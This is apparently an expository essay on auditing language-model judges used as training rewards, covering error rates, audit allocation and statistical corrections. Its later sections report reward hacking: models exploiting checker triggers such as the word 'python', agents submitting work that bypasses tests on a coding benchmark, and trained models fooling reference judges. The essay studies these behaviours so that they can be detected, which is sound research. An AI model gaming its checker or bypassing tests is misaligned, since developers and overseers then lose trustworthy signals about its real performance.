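When Claude Sonnet 5 checked the answers of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, 84% of its verdicts were correct, but its label efficiency was only 0.25, meaning that using the checker would have required four times as many human labels as ignoring it. GPT-5.5 was right on about 80.5% of these questions, so accepting every answer would have scored nearly as well. The best pair, GPT-5.5 checking Llama-3.1-8B, had an accuracy of 89% and a label efficiency of 1.45. Only six of the 56 pairs exceeded 1, and none did on MMMU-Pro, an exam with images. The label efficiency formula also overstates the checkers' benefit, because it assumes unlimited free verdicts and leaves out the work of finding enough known right and wrong answers for calibration. Lee and colleagues similarly found that on Chatbot Arena,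 a collection of human preferences between model responses, none of the judges they evaluated was accurate enough for corrected verdicts to beat human labels alone.

The judge in the earlier two-by-two table, with a J of 0.71, has a label efficiency of almost exactly 1. With prediction-powered inference, the same judge reduces the number of audits needed to about half of what would be needed without the judge, because a random sample of audits also measures the success rate directly. A low label efficiency therefore reflects the correction method as well as the judge.

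Developers who want to use verdicts as rewards should set a minimum for J, and usually a maximum for the false positive rate, alongside any limit on the error rate. Both are harder to check than the error rate. With 100 audits of the judge in the two-by-two table, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for the error rate and 7.3 points for J. For the task type with a 95% success rate, 120 audits would include only about six failures. Even if the judge rejected all six, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate would be 39%.

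### How J affects learning

Rad and colleagues analyse training as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice named after slot machines. For a single task, the model chooses among a few typical ways of answering, some right and some wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that it chooses a wrong one. A right answer earns an average reward equal to the judge's true positive rate, and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate, so the two averages differ by J. Dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ turns this into a gap of $J/\sigma$ in average advantage. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way of answering, $p$ changes over training at the rate

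$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is now the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear. If J is zero, the probability has no tendency to move in either direction. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more common. A noisy judge with a positive J thus slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates required. (Many training runs add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then settles at a point where some wrong answers remain, and a lower J leaves more of them.)

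The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight attempts per problem. The researchers treated unit test results as correct and flipped them at random to produce chosen error rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | New problems solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
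| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.40% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.64% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 15.98% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. The runs were too short to show whether the noisier ones would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The model gained 1.8 percentage points with a judge that made only false positives and 3.2 points with one that made only false negatives. A possible explanation from the equation is that on a problem the model solves 13% of the time, the judge that makes only false negatives gives few rewards, so $\sigma$ is small and each reward counts for more. The model then learns about 2.3 times as fast as with the other judge. But on a problem the model solves 90% of the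 time, the equation predicts that it learns about 2.6 times as fast with the judge that makes only false positives. The experiment therefore supports stricter limits on false positives mainly for task types on which the agent still fails often. The equation does not cover the other reason to fear false positives, which is that an agent can learn to cause them.

This lies outside the analysis, which assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, so that every wrong answer to a task has the same chance of being accepted. Real judges make systematic mistakes. The theory also applies to each task separately, so a task type's average J can mislead. If J is 0.9 on half of a type's tasks and −0.1 on the rest, the average is 0.4, but the agent gets worse at the tasks where J is negative.

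Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much the pattern of errors matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems with three unit tests each. In one condition, they reversed all the test results for every attempt at a problem with a fixed probability. When that probability was 20% (J = 0.6), the average score on new problems was within one percentage point of the score after training without noise. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that 20% noise is harmless.

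At a noise rate of 10%, reversing the test results of whole groups of attempts gave a best score of 0.891, compared with 0.900 without noise. Reversing each result independently at the same rate gave 0.854. Independent reversals changed the ranking of attempts within a group, while whole-group reversals either preserved or reversed it. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few runs. The researchers also drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the mistakes partly averaged out over several passes, whereas a judge that consistently misjudges a problem would repeat its mistake on every pass.

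Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. The agent scored 0.487 before training, and its best score after training began was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge had a single run, and the judges differed in both how many mistakes they made and what kind.

None of this work provides a universal minimum for J. In theory J only has to be above zero, but developers need a margin because J can fall as the agent's failures become more convincing, and because a positive average may include tasks where J is negative.

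### Allocating audits to make decisions

Neyman allocation concentrates audits where they make the overall error rate more precise. For decisions by task type, an audit is most useful where the error rate is close to the threshold, and the type's share of all trajectories is irrelevant. The chance that an estimate falls on the wrong side of a threshold $c$ depends on how many standard errors separate the true rate from $c$. Making that number the same for every type gives

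$$n_h\;\propto\;\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{(p_h-c)^2}.$$

*A New Perspective on Feasibility Determination* (Szechtman and Yücesan, 2008) proves that, for normally distributed observations, this allocation makes the expected number of wrong decisions fall as fast as possible as the budget grows. For yes-or-no data, the paper replaces the formula with an exact version. In one of its examples, two systems with success rates of 92% and 98% are equally far from a boundary of 95%, but the first gets 45% of the samples and the second 19%, because the first has a higher variance.

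The next table applies the formula to the invented example with the 12% threshold. The last row gives the expected number of types, out of five, whose estimated error rate falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

| Task type (invented) | True error rate | Neyman | Variance over squared distance | Same, with floor of 30 | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4% | 204 | 9 | 30 | 120 |
| Web navigation | 15% | 233 | 210 | 195 | 120 |
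| Office documents | 10% | 104 | 334 | 310 | 120 |
| Research reports | 30% | 50 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Database administration | 20% | 9 | 37 | 35 | 120 |
| Types on the wrong side | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

(The exact version for yes-or-no data gives 13, 196, 350, 8 and 33 audits, which is much the same.)

Neyman allocation does worst. It gives coding 204 audits, although far fewer would show that its error rate is below the 12% threshold, and gives database administration only nine. There is a 44% chance that those nine audits find at most one error, which would put the estimated error rate below the threshold.

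The distance formula improves on that, but it gives some task types too few audits. With only ten audits of research reports, the judge's worst type, there is a 15% chance of finding at most one error, which would make the judge look acceptable on them. A minimum of 30 audits per type removes most of that risk. With 600 audits in total, an equal split does just as well, because the formula's proof applies only as the budget becomes very large. With 3,000 audits, and assuming an unlimited supply of tasks of each type, the expected number of misclassified types would be about 0.02 under the distance formula and 0.07 under an equal split. *Dynamic Sampling Allocation Under Finite Simulation Budget for Feasibility Determination* also finds a significant difference between the best allocation for a finite budget and the best one in the limit.

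The case for the formula is even weaker when decisions are based on confidence bounds. The formula gives office documents 334 audits, but deciding whether to trust the judge on that type would probably take 1,550. The 334 audits would make the estimate more accurate but most likely leave the type undecided. If the developers mainly want firm decisions, the auditors should start with the types they have enough audits to decide.

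### When the distances are unknown

Like Neyman's formula, this one requires error rates that the auditors don't yet know. *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance* (2025) describes the same problem in choosing the best of several designs. Nobody can apply the optimal allocation directly, but an algorithm can estimate it and update the estimate as results come in.

Researchers study the version with a threshold as the "thresholding bandit" problem. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare it to an exam, in which any number of candidates can pass, as opposed to a contest for the top places. Their algorithm samples each option once. After that, it always samples the option with the smallest value of

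$$\sqrt{n_h}\,\bigl(|\hat p_h-c|+\varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. Mistakes about options within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold don't count. The value is small for an option that has few samples or appears close to the threshold. Up to constant factors, Locatelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the probability of a mistake fall faster as the budget grows. In their simulations, with ten options and 500 yes-or-no samples, only a method that knew the difficulty of the problem in advance did better. They also note that equal allocation is best when all the options are about equally far from the threshold.

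The tolerance spreads the audits more evenly, so a type right on the threshold would no longer use up the whole budget. If the estimates in the invented example were accurate and $\varepsilon$ were two percentage points, the algorithm would end with about 48, 192, 300, 12 and 48 audits, in the order of the table.

A misleading starting sample can still misdirect the audits. Suppose each type begins with five audits and the judge turns out to be wrong on two of the five office documents, which has a 7% chance of happening. The estimated error rate is then 40%, far above the threshold, so the decision on office documents looks settled. If the other estimates are close to the truth, the algorithm won't return to office documents until the other four types have about 280 audits between them. Szechtman and Yücesan's own algorithm keeps returning to every option for this reason, and they call a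 good starting sample crucial. Their example with five yes-or-no systems used a starting sample of 50,000 observations. Human auditors can't check nearly that many cases, so every type needs a substantial minimum number of audits instead.

Locatelli and colleagues try to avoid making any mistake, whereas Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, minimise the expected number of mistakes. Minimising the expected number suits an audit better if each wrong decision does separate damage, because four correct decisions are then still useful when a fifth is wrong. With either algorithm, the auditors would need confidence bounds designed for adaptive sampling, such as the confidence sequences described earlier.

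The score-based quotas that Liu and colleagues tested show again that more precise averages don't guarantee better decisions. At 250 labels per system, these quotas gave more precise averages for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems but picked the best system in 97.21% of repetitions, compared with 99.07% for proportional allocation. They also recovered fewer of the true top three, 94.5% against 96.2%. Quotas learned from a pilot picked the best system most often of the three methods, in 99.30% of repetitions, but recovered the fewest of the top three, so an allocation that is good for one decision can be poor for a closely related one.

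### Deciding on many types at once

A 5% risk of a false clearance applies to each task type separately, so the risk adds up over 20 types as it does over 20 checkpoints. If all the true error rates are exactly at the threshold, the chance of at least one false clearance is 64%. That is the worst case, because a type with an error rate far above the threshold will almost never pass, but developers don't know how many of their types are close to the threshold.

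The same remedy, called the **Bonferroni correction**, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests, so each of the 20 gets 0.25%. To show that an error rate is below 5%, the auditors then need 117 error-free audits per type instead of 59, or 2,340 instead of 1,180 across all 20 types. The number per test grows slowly as more tests are added. Testing 20 types at each of ten checkpoints makes 200 tests, and each requires 162 error-free audits. The correction remains valid if results for different types are related, for instance because some tasks share a website.

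Sture Holm's refinement clears at least as many types with the same overall guarantee. It applies the strictest standard only to the type with the strongest evidence. If that type passes, the next strongest must meet the standard for 19 tests, the one after that the standard for 18, and so on until one fails. Developers who can tolerate a few false clearances could instead limit the expected share of clearances that are false, which requires fewer audits when many types pass.

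Suppose the auditors in the invented example choose the equal split and find errors at close to the true rates. With five types and an overall risk of 5%, each one-sided bound needs 99% confidence.

| Task type (invented) | Errors in 120 audits | 99% lower bound | 99% upper bound | Decision at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 1.5% | 10.7% | Trust |
| Web navigation | 18 | 8.9% | 24.1% | Undecided |
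| Office documents | 12 | 5.3% | 18.2% | Undecided |
| Research reports | 36 | 21.3% | 40.4% | Do not trust |
| Database administration | 24 | 12.9% | 29.7% | Do not trust |

These are Wilson bounds. With the Neyman quotas and the same error rates, the developers could have decided on coding and research reports but not on database administration. If they had used only the estimates, they would also have cleared office documents. That would have been correct here, but 12 errors in 120 audits are also quite likely if the true rate is 13%.

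### Matching the action to the result

For coding, the developers keep the reward and continue to audit a small random sample between checkpoints. The clearance expires at the next checkpoint, or earlier if any trigger for a new audit occurs.

The developers should also choose in advance what to do with an undecided type. If wrong acceptances do little harm, as is likely for most office documents, they can keep the reward for another period and give the type more audits. If a wrong acceptance could teach the agent something dangerous, they should treat the type as untrusted.

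An untrusted type may still have a useful J. In that case, the developers can try to correct the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two methods. Backward correction replaces the judge's reward $r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J},$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. For the judge in the two-by-two table, an acceptance becomes 1.18 and a rejection −0.22. Real successes then average exactly 1 and real failures exactly 0. When J is small, the correction becomes unstable. With a false positive rate of 83% and a J of 0.12, an acceptance is worth 1.4 and a rejection −6.9, and small mistakes in the estimated rates change these values a great deal.

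The correction also disappears if the training algorithm then standardises rewards within each group. If the judge accepts two of eight attempts, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, whether the rewards for acceptance and rejection are 1 and 0 or 1.18 and −0.22. Giving each task type its own corrected reward values doesn't help, because all the attempts in a group belong to the same task. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the standardisation and use the corrected values directly in the update.

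Forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update from each accepted attempt by FNR and from each rejected attempt by FNR − 1, which are +0.13 and −0.87 for the judge in the table. These weights average zero over real successes and −J over real failures. As long as J is positive, the expected update therefore pushes the agent away from failures and points in the same direction as training on true rewards. In tests on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, both methods beat uncorrected training and came close to training without noise, and forward correction was more stable under heavy noise.

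Both methods assume that the judge's mistakes don't depend on what the agent wrote. Cai and colleagues also tested noise that broke this assumption, and the corrections still helped. But no correction based on average rates can identify which acceptances are false. To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues had a second model re-check a random sample of rejected answers and treated every accepted answer as correct. Trusting acceptances this way is reasonable for a strict rule-based checker, but a lenient language model judge would need human audits of its acceptances too.

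Adding a second check addresses false positives more directly. For database administration, a program could inspect the database after each attempt. The developers could also require two judges to accept the attempt. If both judges have the error rates from the two-by-two table and make mistakes independently, the false positive rate falls from 15.8% to 2.5% and the false negative rate rises from 12.9% to 24.1%. J barely changes, from 0.71 to 0.73, so the benefit is mostly fewer false positives. If both judges make the same mistakes, nothing improves. The developers have to audit the combined check as they would a new judge, and they can start by running it on the trajectories people have already audited.

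Having people grade every trajectory of a task type is practical only if there are few of them or each is quick to audit. At the audit times assumed earlier, reading all 500 database trajectories would take 500 hours per period, and reading the 2,500 research reports would take 5,000 hours. The developers could train on fewer research tasks and have people grade every attempt. Grading only some of the attempts at a task works less well, because the group's mean and standard deviation would still depend on the judge's verdicts on the rest.

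The last option is to remove the type from training. If the audit shows that J is zero or negative, developers should do this immediately, since a longer run would at best achieve nothing. Rad and colleagues also warn that a penalty for moving away from the starting model can prevent complete collapse but can't make a misleading judge useful. If J is clearly positive, removing the type may do more harm than good. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, training with the weaker judge produced a much worse agent than training with unit tests, but that agent was still far better than it had been before training. Developers can check for a similar benefit by training briefly with the judge and having people grade the agent on a few dozen new tasks of that type before and after.

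## When a low error rate is misleading

Suppose the developers in the invented example trust the judge on coding because it made 5 errors in 120 audits. Those audits covered only the agent's behavior at the time. If the agent later starts producing a kind of failure that the judge always accepts, training will make that failure more common. The 4% error rate also doesn't distinguish scattered mistakes from one kind of failure that the judge reliably accepts.

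This objection to error rates assumes that errors an agent can learn to trigger do much more damage than other errors, that agents find these errors, and that auditors notice too late.

### Random and exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review of 58 studies that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other property, such as a keyword. An agent can't learn to cause a random error, but a systematic wrong acceptance is **exploitable** if the agent can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

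The clearest comparison comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one error at a time to the checker. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved on a single try.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
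| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 percentage points, while accepting any answer containing the word "python" lowered it by 85. With the "python" trigger, the models began writing Python code they couldn't run and making up its output. With the trigger "Certainly", they put the word before their ordinary working. This was harmless in itself, but once almost every attempt earned the reward, the models had little left to learn from.

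The trigger did much less damage when it was unreliable. When "python" caused a false acceptance only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 updates. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was almost normal. This is probably because a correct answer always earned the reward, so solving the problems earned more reward than using the trigger once the model could solve more than half of them.

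Whether a model finds a trigger also depends on how it already writes. A version of Qwen trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the same flaw in the checker did it no harm. In tests of three-word triggers, rewarding "Reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start, drove accuracy to 2%. With "Let me verify", which appeared in 5.9%, accuracy still reached 89%. Outputs containing either phrase were worse than average by about the same small amount, but the rarer phrase disappeared before training could reinforce it.

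Agents exploit the flaws of real judges too. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge was susceptible to stock openings, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers. But agents don't always discover a judge's flaws. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Gupta and Joshi report that models exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 updates, but never the other two.

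Random errors are much less harmful. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments on Python problems, reversing the test results for whole groups of attempts 30% of the time lowered scores by about 2 points, although the loss was substantial at 40%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so tolerance varies by model.

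There is little evidence about agents, but Wang and colleagues ran one small experiment in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter phone agent on simple tasks for 300 updates, once with each source of reward. The agent's best success rate was 54.6% with rule-based rewards, 45.4% with a judge that was 92.2% accurate, and 42.6% and 39.9% with two judges that were both 88.8% accurate. Of those two, the judge with fewer wrong acceptances produced the better result, but the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the final checkpoint. No run collapsed, and the most accurate judge produced a better agent than the other two judges did. Three judges and 300 updates are too few to rule out exploitation in longer runs.

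### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a flawed checker makes wrong acceptances more common. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the model gives a correct response, $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong one that the checker accepts, and $p=p_G+p_H$ the acceptance rate. The wrong share of acceptances is $q=p_H/p$. Training raises $p$, and the reward is the same however $p$ divides between the two. Writing rates of change with dots, correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

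$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p .$$

For example, suppose the checker accepts 60% of responses and a tenth of those are wrong ($q = 0.1$). If the acceptance rate rises by one percentage point and $q$ rises by more than about 1.5 points, the model becomes less correct overall.

The second result concerns when $q$ grows. For correct responses (G), wrongly accepted ones (H) and rejected ones (N), let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the group's log-probability, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest. Then $q$ grows exactly when

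$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0 .$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ because wrong acceptances contribute more to each update when they are more common. The first term is positive if the changes that make the model's responses correct instead of rejected also push it towards the exploit. In the simplest case, the model chooses among three responses, one of each kind, with a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so the share of wrong acceptances grows only if they already outnumber correct ones.

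Language models share parameters across all their responses, so the tipping point can be lower. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness rose when $q$ started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell at 0.5. The initial error rate therefore matters, which weakens the objection. Auditors can estimate $q$ by checking accepted trajectories, but nobody knows the tipping point for a real agent.

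Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record, which contains the tasks, responses, verdicts and model parameters, can't reveal wrong acceptances on its own. Two worlds could have the same checker, with every accepted response correct in one and some wrong in the other. Training doesn't use information about which responses are actually correct, so both worlds would produce the same records with the same probabilities. Any alarm based only on the record would go off equally often in both, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't help.

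The proof allows for any assignment of right and wrong to the accepted responses. A person who reads an empty answer knows that it didn't solve the problem, but this knowledge isn't in the record. Stronger models can also supply outside knowledge, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in the training judge or the stronger judge can't widen the gap between their scores, so a widening gap suggests exploitation. But in a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained against reasoning judges learned to fool the stronger reference judge as well.

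Audit labels can also correct the training itself. If $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the wrong acceptances that auditors have identified, Moya and colleagues add to each update the term

$$u=-\lambda\,P_\perp\nabla p_{H_A}.$$

The gradient points towards more of those wrong acceptances, so the minus sign pushes the model away from them, with a strength set by $\lambda$. The projection $P_\perp$ removes any part of the push that would change how fast the acceptance rate rises, so each reduction in wrong acceptances becomes an equal gain in correct responses. Without the projection, the push can also suppress correct responses, because they share parameters with the wrong ones.

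One test of the correction used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted response was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a quarter of accepted responses were audited.

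The theory's guarantee requires a fixed checker that never rejects a correct response, and audits that cover essentially all the wrong acceptances the model produces. The judge in the two-by-two table rejects 12.9% of real successes. With such a judge, total correctness can fall even while the correction works on the accepted responses. The experiment also made the exploit easy to find by planting the hint and training the model on examples of copying it.

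The number of audits required is a bigger obstacle. If the judge in the invented example accepts 60% of the 50,000 trajectories, auditing a quarter of the acceptances would take 7,500 audits, and the budget is 600. Auditing a quarter of the acceptances in database administration alone would take 75, though nobody has tested the method on agents or with so few labels. The arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also needed a lot of reliable feedback. Using a perfect checker on every tenth update mostly repaired the milder failures, but preventing the "python" collapse required using the checker on every second update.

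### How common an exploit must be before an audit finds it

Even an audit designed only to estimate an error rate can catch an exploit. If the exploit appears in a share $x$ of a stratum's trajectories, the chance that $n$ random audits include at least one case is $1-(1-x)^n$.

| Share of trajectories with the exploit | 50 audits | 120 audits | 300 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 11% | 26% |
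| 1% | 39% | 70% | 95% |
| 3% | 78% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Fifty audits could miss a trick that an agent uses in 1% of its attempts, but they are very unlikely to miss one it uses in 10%. The phrase "Reason step by" was already so common in the initial outputs that 50 random audits of them would almost certainly include a wrong acceptance. However, the researchers tested only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs. They also found that training could amplify a fairly rare trigger if outputs containing it were better than average, and that accuracy then levelled off too early.

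Auditors can sample a trajectory that contains an exploit without recognising the exploit. On coding, where the judge's error rate is 4%, they expect two errors in 50 audits. An exploit in 1% of trajectories raises that to about 2.5, which nobody would notice, while an exploit in 10% raises it to about seven. Auditors can notice an exploit earlier if they record why each verdict was wrong, because two wrong acceptances with the same unusual cause are more informative than the total number of errors.

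An exploit can also spread between audits. When the arithmetic checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 updates. An audit every few hundred updates would find the problem only after the damage was done. If a period in the invented example covers 400 updates, the 150 audits in the continuous sample average about one every three updates. Once a trick appears in over half of all trajectories, the auditors will probably draw a case within the next few updates. The developers can then return to an earlier checkpoint, if they saved one and can fix the judge before they resume.

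### Searching for exploits directly

A targeted search can find rare exploits sooner. Usually a language model reads every trajectory and flags suspicious ones for people to check. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score all 1,300 attempts by agents at 20 long programming tasks. In 13.8% of the attempts, the agent took at least one step towards cheating, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the tests. The rate of such submissions was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, so a search that finds little with one agent may find much more with another. None of the detected cheats earned a reward, because the benchmark had several layers of defence. Desai and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because they don't know how many cheats the search missed.

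A search for cheats can miss many of them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 synthetic coding trajectories, about half of which contained a cheat. On macro-F1, which reflects both missed cheats and false alarms, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared ten. Models were good at spotting altered tests and poor at spotting cheats that required understanding the purpose of the task. They also tended to excuse a cheat if the user in the trajectory had accepted the result. Newer models may do better, but comparing several trajectories should still help, and reinforcement learning already produces groups of attempts at the same task to compare.

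Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of the 8,000 office document trajectories in the invented example, or 80 cases. A search flags 200 trajectories, including 48 of the 80. If auditors read ten of the flagged trajectories, chosen at random, they have a 94% chance of finding the exploit, compared with 39% for 50 random audits of the whole stratum. If the search can't detect the exploit, its flags are no more useful for finding it than random draws, so the random audits have to continue alongside the search.

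Including the trajectories found by the search in the error rate would bias it, because they were selected for looking suspicious. In this example, the judge is wrong on 10% of all office documents but on about 31% of the flagged ones. Pooling 50 random audits with 50 flagged ones would give an expected error rate of about 20%, twice the true rate. The simplest solution is to estimate the error rate from the random sample alone and use the search only to find problems. Alternatively, the auditors can make the flagged trajectories a separate stratum before drawing any samples, with a weight of 200/8,000, or 2.5%. The unflagged trajectories have an error rate of about 9.5%, so the weighted estimate is 0.025 × 31% + 0.975 × 9.5%, or about 10%.

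Some tests of the judge need no human audit because the right verdict is known in advance. Developers can submit empty answers, lone punctuation marks or stock openings and count how many the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted such inputs 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Both models are old, but the test is easy enough to run on every new judge. Developers should also repeat it after repairing a judge. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, retraining a judge on known tricks prevented the collapses seen earlier, but a new search still found inputs that it wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

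### When the auditors are wrong

The error rates so far depend on the auditor's verdict being correct, but the two experts in Lù and colleagues' study agreed on only 89.3% of web trajectories. In Wang and colleagues' study, two to four people labelled each phone trajectory, and the average agreement between pairs was 88.4%. If each reviewer is wrong with probability $e$, and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so both figures imply that a single reviewer is wrong about 6% of the time.

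That is too often for checking a 5% threshold. If the judge's true error rate is $p$ and the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the judge's, the two disagree on a share

$$d=p+e-2pe$$

of trajectories. With $e$ at 6%, a perfect judge would appear to have an error rate of 6%, and a judge with a true rate of 5% would appear to have one of 10.4%. More audits would only measure the wrong number more precisely. Auditors can solve the formula for $p$, but if their estimate of $e$ is off by one percentage point, the answer is off by about one point too.

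Double review makes wrong verdicts less common. Two people review every trajectory, and a third decides when they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the final verdict is wrong only about 1% of the time. Each trajectory takes 2.1 audits on average, so a budget of 600 covers about 284 trajectories. At a true error rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, the same as for 600 single reviews corrected with the formula. Double review is the better choice here because its result depends much less on guessing $e$.

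A method that needs fewer audits is to get further opinions only when the first reviewer disagrees with the judge. In the same example, 10.4% of trajectories would need a second look, and more than half of those disagreements would be the reviewer's mistake. Settling them by majority vote gives an apparent error rate of about 5.3%, close to the true 5%, and requires only 16% more audits than single review.

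If auditors use a second reviewer only when the judge and the first reviewer disagree, they will miss failures that fool both. An agent that learns to produce convincing failures would make such cases more common. Auditors should also send a random share of the agreements to a second reviewer and weight those results to account for the sampling rate. Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdict or each other's. Even then, extra reviewers can't correct a mistake they all make.

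Reliability probably varies by task type, but there is little direct evidence. The 89.3% figure comes from one agent's attempts on one benchmark, so it may not hold for other web tasks, let alone for research reports. Software engineers who reviewed the trajectories for Deshpande and colleagues rejected more of them in subjective categories, such as gaming a measure of code complexity. Judging a research report may involve similar disagreements about what counts as success, which are less likely for a coding task with a clear specification.

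Such differences can make a good judge look bad. Suppose its true error rate is 4% on both coding tasks and research reports, but a single reviewer is wrong on 2% of the coding tasks and 15% of the reports. The apparent error rates would be 5.8% and 17.8%. Under a 12% threshold, the developers would stop trusting the judge on research reports because of the reviewers' mistakes.

Auditors should therefore measure agreement between reviewers separately for each task type. With fifty double reviews, they can estimate a reviewer's error rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish 2% from 15%. They can also compare how often the judge disagrees with a reviewer and how often two reviewers disagree with each other. If the two rates are equal and the mistakes are independent, the judge is as accurate as one reviewer. For types where reviewers often disagree, a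 more precise definition of success may help more than a larger audit.
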